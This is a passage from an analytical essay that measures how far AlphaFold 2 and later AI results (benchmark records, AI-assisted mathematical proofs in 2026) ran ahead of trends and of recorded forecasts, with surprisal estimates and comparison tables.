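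AlphaFold 1 took first place, although it made the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. On the hard targets, the best scores rose from around 40 in 2016 to over 60. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a protein structure prediction researcher who had also competed that year, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold 1's advance was about 1.8 times that of a normal round since 2012. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, or 1.6 years ahead of the usual pace. He noted that the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large but made hardly any headlines.

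### What AlphaFold 2 changed

AlphaFold 1, like its rivals, worked from a statistical summary of the aligned sequences, mostly about pairs of columns. AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences directly as input. It processes them with attention, a mechanism also used in GPT-3, which calculates how much each piece of the input should influence every other piece. The network can learn to ignore a sequence included in the alignment by mistake, and it can detect patterns involving three or more positions, which pairwise statistics miss. It also keeps an estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related in space. An early estimate that two parts of the chain are close together affects how the network processes the sequences next.

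DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 as a single system, from sequence to final structure. In AlphaFold 1, the network predicted distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure turned them into a shape. The predicted distances could be inconsistent. If the network put amino acid A 5 ångströms from B, and B 5 from C, but A 20 from C, no shape could satisfy all three. AlphaFold 2's network produces the positions of the atoms itself, and training adjusts every layer to make those positions more accurate. The last part of the network is built so that rotating or moving the protein doesn't change its predicted shape. The network therefore doesn't have to learn this from examples, which helps because only about 170,000 known structures were available for training. The network also feeds its output back in to refine it, and estimates its error at each position.

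In 2018, AlQuraishi and a group that included John Ingraham each built a system trained to predict a protein's structure directly from its sequence. Neither system could compete with the leading methods, partly because both made little use of aligned sequences. AlphaFold 2's method therefore had forerunners, but anyone looking only at scores would have overlooked them, just as they would have overlooked the Go-playing networks of 2014.

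DeepMind had more computing power than its strongest academic competitors, the groups of David Baker and Yang Zhang. It trained the final network for a few weeks on chips roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics cards, while those groups said they had used about four cards for a couple of weeks. The Oxford student calls this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the figures imply something closer to 25 to 50 times. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other competitors together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but divided among many groups that kept their work from one another. AlQuraishi made a similar point in 2018: only a handful of researchers had worked on Go, while protein structure had dozens of groups and probably a few hundred people. If there was a jump in effort, it came from concentrating effort in one team, since the field was already large.

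### The 2020 result

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Of the 92 protein domains it counts (sections of a protein that fold as a unit), 87 scored above 70 and 58 scored above 90. Nearly all the predictions came from the automatic system, with manual intervention in a few difficult cases.

CASP ranks groups by summed z-scores, which add up how many standard deviations a group's prediction is above the average for each target. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0, and Baker's group came second with 90.8. (*Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* gives 92.1 for Baker's group.) These scores measure a group's lead over its rivals, so they can't show how far AlphaFold 2 was above the trend. The same lead would also look larger if the rivals all performed alike.

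AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, counts AlphaFold 2 as best on 88 of 97 targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four on which another group scored higher. AlQuraishi's total seems to include four targets for which DeepMind made no prediction, and without those the two counts nearly agree.

The assessors saw the predictions in August 2020, under the name "group 427". Nick Grishin, one of them, remarked that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and his colleagues could check using a protein from the membrane of a microbe. They had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without working out its structure, so there was no answer to copy. Researchers can interpret such data by starting from a model that is already close to the correct structure. Lupas's team made the protein a target and solved its structure easily with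 AlphaFold 2's model. The next best models scored around 55 and had the overall fold right, but were poor starting points.

### How many years ahead

The rounded scores for the hard targets were about 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 85 in 2020. On the raw scale, that gives

$$\frac{85 - 60}{(60-40)/2} - 2 = \frac{25}{10} - 2 = 0.5 \text{ years}$$

As with ImageNet, one can also treat the distance from a perfect score as an error and plot its logarithm or its reciprocal. The second column of figures below shows what happens if the 2020 score should have been 90:

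| Scale | Years ahead, with 85 in 2020 | Years ahead, with 90 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of the gap to 100 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Reciprocal of the gap to 100 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

AlphaFold 2 could quite possibly have scored 90 with better laboratory data or easier proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the hardest proteins also tended to have the poorest laboratory data, so part of the missing 15 points may be experimental error. Each round also uses new proteins, and the 2020 targets were the hardest so far, judging by how little they resembled known structures. AlphaFold 2 might have scored higher on the 2018 targets. These uncertainties barely matter on the raw scale, but on the reciprocal scale five more points would double the lead. The logarithmic and reciprocal scales are less trustworthy here than for ImageNet, because much of the remaining gap may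 have nothing to do with the program.

The choice of past trend matters even more. The 10 points a year in the calculation come from a single step, and DeepMind's own first entry was responsible for much of it. AlQuraishi's factor of 1.8 implies that a normal round was worth about 11 points, or 5.6 a year. Counting both of DeepMind's programs from 2016 at that rate gives

$$\frac{85-40}{5.6} - 4 \approx 4 \text{ years}$$

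The best estimate on the raw score is that DeepMind's two entries together were a few years ahead of the trend, which is below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. This estimate leaves out the standstill because progress had clearly sped up by 2018, so the years from 2002 to 2018 don't form a single trend. If they were included, and hard targets had already scored about 40 in 2002, the average gain would be only 1.25 points a year and AlphaFold 2 would be 18 years ahead.

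Because the contest was held every two years, its results don't show whether DeepMind gained the 25 points steadily or within a few months. The interval may also have made progress less even, because groups kept their discoveries to themselves until the results came out. In 2018 AlQuraishi thought that combining Xu's predicted distances with Zhang's folding software might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, but each group had only its own part.

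Although a lead of a few years seems small, the result shocked the whole field, partly because equal gains in GDT_TS aren't equally useful. A biologist can learn roughly how the chain runs from a prediction that scores 60, but one that scores 85 or 90 can often replace months of laboratory work.

### AlQuraishi's written and recalled forecasts

In a December 2018 post, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend, including AlphaFold 1, continued, then in four years the problem might count as solved for the overall fold, with a mean GDT_TS of about 85 on the hard targets. He warned that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and suspected that people had left the 2018 conference too optimistic. He also called something like a solution "conceivable within ~5 years".

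This registered forecast gives a number and a date but no probability, so we can't use it to calculate the surprise in bits. Its date was two years too late, since the best models reached about 85 on hard targets in 2020. The forecast was also conditional on new ideas, which AlphaFold 2 had.

His 2020 post describes the earlier forecast more loosely, as a median between 70 and 90 by 2022. It adds an expectation he had never written down, that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. But 58 of 92 did so in 2020. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80, and a few days later he was astonished to learn the real figure.

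AlphaFold 2 was a moderate surprise judged by AlQuraishi's written forecast, but an enormous one judged by the forecast he recalled. Hindsight usually makes a result seem more expected than it was, but he remembered this one as less expected than his written forecast implies. When people on Twitter credited him with having predicted the result in 2018, he denied it. The two forecasts are compatible. He expected programs to get the fold right by 2022, so most of his surprise was about the fine details, which he thought would take much longer and perhaps need simulations of the physics.

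### The comparison with ImageNet

AlQuraishi disagreed with commentators who called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein science. In his view, an ImageNet moment is when deep learning first beats conventional methods and makes a field take notice. The closest equivalent in his field was a 2016 paper by Xu, which used a deep network to predict which amino acids touch. He thought AlphaFold 2 was a much bigger advance, as if the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 had arrived in 2012, and that the actual 2012 result was incremental by comparison.

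The scores support only part of this. On the hard targets, the gap to a perfect score fell 63% between 2018 and 2020, from 40 points to 15. ImageNet's best error rate fell 55% between 2011 and 2013. Even if the true 2020 score was 90, the gap fell 75%, a reduction ImageNet programs achieved in about three years, by 2014. On this measure, AlphaFold 2 was a somewhat larger advance than AlexNet and the next year of improvements combined, but far short of eight years of progress at once.

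AlQuraishi's case is stronger when judged by how much work remained. After AlexNet, image recognition researchers still had years of obvious work ahead, whereas AlphaFold 2 left little to do on single proteins except unusual cases.

CASP's separate test of predicted contacts offers a check on his claim about Xu. From 2000 to 2014, accuracy on the most confident predictions stayed at around 20%. It rose to just under 50% in 2016 and to about 70% in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the 2016 rise to better classical statistics and only the 2018 rise to convolutional networks. So unlike AlexNet, Xu's paper did not visibly transform the contest in the year it appeared. But deep learning was in wide use by the next round, just as ImageNet's competitors had switched to it by the round after AlexNet. The label fits Xu's paper fairly well as the first convincing demonstration, but 2018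 is a better date if the label requires a whole field and the newspapers to take notice.

### What others expected

Lupas and colleagues write that nobody was prepared for AlphaFold 2, because its predecessor had been "more incremental than transformational". The Oxford student had chosen structure prediction for a doctorate, assuming that a solution was still several years away, and now wondered whether to change topics.

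Forecasters on Metaculus were more optimistic, and from early 2019 they gave a probability of more than 80% to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. If the chance was the same every year, 80% over twelve years implies about 24% for the first two, so a breakthrough by the end of 2020 carried about 2 bits of surprise. The surprise could be higher, since the forecasters may have expected most of the chance to fall in later years. It could also be lower, because AlphaFold 2 did not strictly meet the question's criteria, and a lesser breakthrough must have been at least as likely as the one they were asked about.

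DeepMind does not seem to have published a forecast, but its team must have had a good idea of its results months before the announcement. By the summer of 2020, the team was testing the whole system every day, and the program estimated the error in each prediction. The organisers later rated those estimates at 0.91 out of 1. During the contest, the team used them to find weak predictions and redo them. There is no record of how early in the project the team became confident.

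Other researchers had early evidence of DeepMind's progress but couldn't recognize it. Earlier in 2020, the CASP community had worked together to predict the structures of ten proteins from the new coronavirus, and DeepMind contributed models. The researchers used various methods to estimate which models were the most accurate, but the methods hardly agreed. Laboratories later solved two of the ten structures, and DeepMind's models turned out to be by far the best. Only one method had ranked a DeepMind model first, and only for one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that methods that look for agreement among models failed because DeepMind's were so unlike the rest.

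### The response, and the word "solved"

The results came out on Monday 30 November 2020, a few hours before the online conference began. Moult told attendees that the problem was solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi's impression was that most of them agreed. AlQuraishi wrote in his post that the core of his field had been "blown to pieces".

Complaints followed within days. In 2018 DeepMind had explained enough for other groups to reproduce its results, but AlQuraishi wrote that its 2020 talk barely described the method. By the Oxford student's count, just over a third of the written questions to the speakers were about whether DeepMind would release its code. The organisers later agreed that the presentation had fallen short of what they expect, though they doubted that the delay did much harm. After 2018 DeepMind had taken many months to publish full details and had released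 no code, yet other groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 by 2020.

DeepMind published the full method in 2021, released the code, and opened a database of predicted structures with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The same year, Baker's academic group reported similar accuracy from its own deep learning system and put the system on a public server. The group had replicated the result in less than a year, about as long as vision researchers had needed to catch up with AlexNet, though most of the field had not thought such accuracy possible so soon.

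In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), the crowd put a 90% probability on DeepMind's parent company winning again at CASP15 in 2022. It did not win, a surprise of 3.3 bits, which is larger than the rough estimate above for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind did not enter, but other entrants used its methods widely. In the category for complexes (several proteins bound together), one group submitted predictions from DeepMind's published program as a baseline. They came 31st, with a summed z-score of 12.3 against the winner's 35.4. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

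Researchers disputed the word "solved" from the start. Some objected that AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins, while a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that on the hard targets of 2020, accuracy no longer depended on how many relatives a protein had, though DeepMind's larger tests found some dependence with fewer than about 30 sequences. Critics also objected that the program predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain gets there. The organisers answered that a protein may not need a special route, because its energy falls steadily as it folds, and they noted that artificial proteins fold correctly although nobody designed a route for them. Lupas and colleagues dismissed some of the objections as semantics but called AlphaFold 2 a first step, since it left out how proteins move and bind to one another.

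AlQuraishi defended the word in a narrower sense, arguing that the scientific uncertainty was gone and that most of the remaining cases were engineering problems, though possibly very hard ones. He predicted that going from single proteins to complexes would be easier than reaching AlphaFold 2 had been. He was partly right. CASP (2026) describes a large increase in accuracy on complexes in 2022, but an apparent plateau in 2024. CASP's call for new targets lists complexes of antibodies and their target molecules as a major failure of current methods.

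Researchers now usually describe structure prediction for single proteins as "largely solved". *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* calls the folds of single domains nearly solved after the 2024 round, mainly for proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure. It warns that loops and side chains can still be wrong. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved the team. Moult told her that DeepMind had done what it set out to do, but that problems such as predicting how proteins change shape were not fully solved.

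Two more years of equally large advances followed AlexNet. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (couteiral) argues that nothing similar followed AlphaFold 2, which was still the field's most significant advance five years later. There was little room left for another large advance on single proteins. The contest's organisers now look for targets that AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 program, gets wrong. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first on single proteins in the 2026 contest, with a system that runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses the best result.

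## 2021 to 2026: forecasts written down in advance

Hardly anyone wrote down a probability before AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2, so the evidence on how surprising they were is mostly people's recollections, plus a handful of Metaculus questions. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts and later scored them against the results.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any program would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, a collection of competition problems that Steinhardt's own group had released, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams running from high school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether programs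 could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth whether they could classify pictures altered to fool them. Each forecast was a full probability distribution, so Steinhardt could also check how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty.

When the forecasting contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Programs improved somewhat faster than forecast on videos but more slowly on altered pictures.

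Google published its 50.3% score on MATH on the day the forecasts closed. If it had published a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their forecast for June 2025 is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on a single day. They predicted just over 50%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high when he first saw it, and Google's result came three years earlier than that forecast.

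Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. That limit can't explain the whole miss, because Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 without it. The 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given about a 75% chance that the best score would still be below this level in 2026. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters should have looked at how fast scores rise on newly published tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can supply a passage's last word, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That is only one example, but MATH, like ImageNet in 2012, was a test with almost no history.

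In July 2022 Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the following June. The best MATH score turned out to be 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write out its solutions step by step. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that this score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but again far too low on MMLU, although they had an extra month of information and could have read his reasoning online.

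GPT-4 also set the MMLU record. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The result didn't surprise him, but paid forecasters were badly wrong about it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. These are the probabilities that each group had assigned to what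 happened on the four AI tests, with the surprisal in brackets:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25.0% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

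The Olympiad result surprised the superforecasters by 5.4 bits, even though they had thought about the question and argued over it. That is much more than the 0.64 bits by which AlphaGo's win in Seoul had surprised Metaculus forecasters.

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and someone who underestimated that would have missed on every row. The superforecasters' misses are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones, so it would be a mistake to add up the column. The total, about 15 bits of surprise or odds of one in 32,000, would be correct only if the outcomes were independent.

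The specialists did better on AI, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. In 2023, Steinhardt had also judged the tournament's AI specialists to be ahead of its superforecasters. A year earlier he had thought the typical machine-learning researcher would do even worse than Hypermind's forecasters, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any program. He suspects that the difference is partly effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas specialists in the tournament had to give exact numbers and were rewarded for accuracy.

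A less flattering explanation is that specialists expect more from their own technology whether or not it delivers. The climate questions fit this. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

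Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such methods do well, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

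### One year ahead

Forecasts over a single year have come closer. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, a website called AI Digest asked the public to predict AI's progress during 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* records. The 421 respondents were unusual. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the field):

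| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
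| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were too low on hacking, too high on software faults, and nearly exact on mathematics and machine learning. They had some help, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already reached 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

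The forecasters' biggest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. The three companies' actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even from there, the 3.4-fold growth the forecasters expected would have produced only about $22 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated public worry about technology by more than a factor of three. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later.

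Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in that survey. In January 2026 she published predictions for the year, including one about AI models' "time horizons". METR, a group that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, her review of the predictions on Planned Obsolescence, that forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. By the summer she also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although that case was less clear on closer inspection.

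The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field that ends with about ten predictions, has a longer record. Of 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These counts can't be converted into bits. A score of 48% may deserve credit if the predictions were daring, since a forecaster can score 90% by picking only safe ones.

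### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to track how the same people's views change. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people from industry and researchers at policy institutes, and they answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds.

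The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It included a question on a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires success on 80% of tasks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of December and less than half an hour below the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows that superforecasters had come to expect faster progress on this measure than experts did. They expected a model to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

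Experts and superforecasters both slightly raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, the average among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

### Reasoning models and the test for a trend break

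The trend that all of these forecasters were trying to predict may have changed during the period they were forecasting. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which the field calls reasoning models because they write out many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

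Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests whether progress sped up. It uses four measures: METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from several mathematics tests, an index from WeirdML (a set of unusual programming tasks), and Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The method behind the last of these deserves explanation because it deals with a problem that troubled the ImageNet figures, namely that scores flatten out as they near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

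$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

On a test with steepness 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of capability takes it to 73%, another to 88% and another to 95%, so equal steps in capability add fewer percentage points as scores approach 100%. Because the tests have models in common, a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests puts all the models and tests on one scale, and an old model can be compared with a new one that never took the same test. The fit assumes that a single number can describe a model, but Claude models, for example, do better on programming than their number predicts and worse on a test that involves images.

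Epoch then tried eight curves on each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Two others allowed a break. One used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the other used a computer to determine whether and where to bend the line. The remaining five curved upwards, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve will always fit past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to only the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. Epoch also removed data points in turn to see whether the best curve changed.

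The pair of separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. It may also be because the WeirdML data go back only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

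Nobody could have run such a test in 2012. There had been only two ImageNet contests before AlexNet, and a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass exactly through two points. There was no third result to test which of them predicted best. Epoch wanted at least four or five points before making its first prediction. Even so, its study does not establish the shape of the new trend, because several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch also knew in hindsight, in 2026, that reasoning models were a natural place to split the data, which was not obvious to anyone extrapolating in the summer of 2024.

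The index also allows a years-ahead figure of the kind used for the four older results. Epoch AI puts the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-mini at 136.6 in September, with a trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models:

$$\frac{136.6 - 130.0}{6} - 0.2 \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

If the past rate is calculated only from the record-holders between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is 3 points a year and the lead becomes 2.0 years. Either way, the initial jump was modest and, as with AlexNet, most of the change came after it. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and by June 2026 the leading one, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 3.4 years ahead of the trend of 6 points a year.

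### The mathematics of 2026

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September that year about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed.

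About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That was 3.3 bits of surprise for the median expert.

The real surprise was probably somewhat smaller, because some of the panel's doubts were about the prize rather than the mathematics. A solution can't win until at least two years after publication, and many of the more sceptical panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. The panel was also deeply divided. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds for 2030, and many of them cited a remark by the head of DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which a different company solved. The sceptics tended to argue that the existing kind of AI could only recombine known techniques.

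Forecasts on Metaculus were later still. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about AI solving a Millennium problem alone, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal, a requirement that adds delay. With 14 forecasters, the median was December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030. With 17, the median was December 2035 and the chance 26.5%. The group was so small that one or two new forecasts could account for the shift. Figures listed beside isinlor's *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI* (2020) show that in late 2025 the median was June 2035, from 20 forecasters. They also cover a broader question, on when anyone, human or AI, would solve the next Millennium problem. Its 61 forecasters had a median of September 2031 and gave a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028.

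A bigger result came two months after Navier–Stokes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from an easily described set, lie on a single vertical line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

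*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. If 2035 was their median and they thought every year equally likely to bring a proof, they gave any one year a chance of about 7%, and the surprise was nearly 4 bits. This estimate rests on a passing remark, and forecasts on distant questions often go months without being updated.

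They had good reasons to update. On 6 October OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, including a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the computer scientist Aaronson, notes that mathematicians had long known every nontrivial zero lies less than half a unit from the critical line, and that AI had lowered that bound to three eighths. This was a clear precursor, since it came from the same sort of system working on the same problem. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from a proof, and he replied that one could no longer be sure of such things. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, still calls the news a huge surprise, even after everything that had happened that year.

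### The revisions of November 2026

Some forecasters changed their view of AI as a whole that month. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive. It had already changed its forecasts during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date by which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change.

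Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this "very unexpected" and calculate that it is five months ahead of their own scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

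The November revisions measure surprise as a change of belief, because none of the dates the group predicted has arrived yet. They also depend heavily on METR's figure, which is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But people who already expected very fast progress, and had reviewed the evidence three months before, still found they had expected too little.

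Large revisions are common in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a big survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between surveys a year apart. It adds that too few forecasts have been resolved to show whose long-range judgement deserves trust. Forecasters still disagree widely. The AI Futures Project's members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In the spring, the expert panel's median for AI that outperforms strong professionals in all desk-based occupations was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. The panel answered before the autumn's proofs and may have changed its view since, and its question also required most panellists to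 agree that such AI exists. Those differences could explain a few years of the gap but hardly all of it.

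## Proposed common patterns and how well they fit

The table compares the four results. The ranges in its first row cover only the more reasonable choices of scale and past trend.

| | AlexNet | AlphaGo | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years ahead of trend | 3 to 6 | 6 to 12 for the first version, 14 or more for the last | 0.5 (size) to 2 (perplexity) | 0.5 to 5 |
| What insiders expected | To win, unless a rival also had a breakthrough | To match the best players | A lower loss, with unknown new abilities | Good results, months ahead of the news; no forecast on record |
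| What other experts expected | A gain of a couple of points | A win in 5 to 10 years | Shrinking gains from size | A solution some years later |
| Precursor result | Speech recognition, 2011 | Move-predicting networks, 2014 | GPT-2, 2019 | AlphaFold 1, 2018 |
| Effort jump | Data, open to every entrant | Staff and hardware | Money and hardware | Hardware, and one concentrated team |
| Time until the field adopted the method | About 1 year | Already under way | About 1 year | Less than 1 year |
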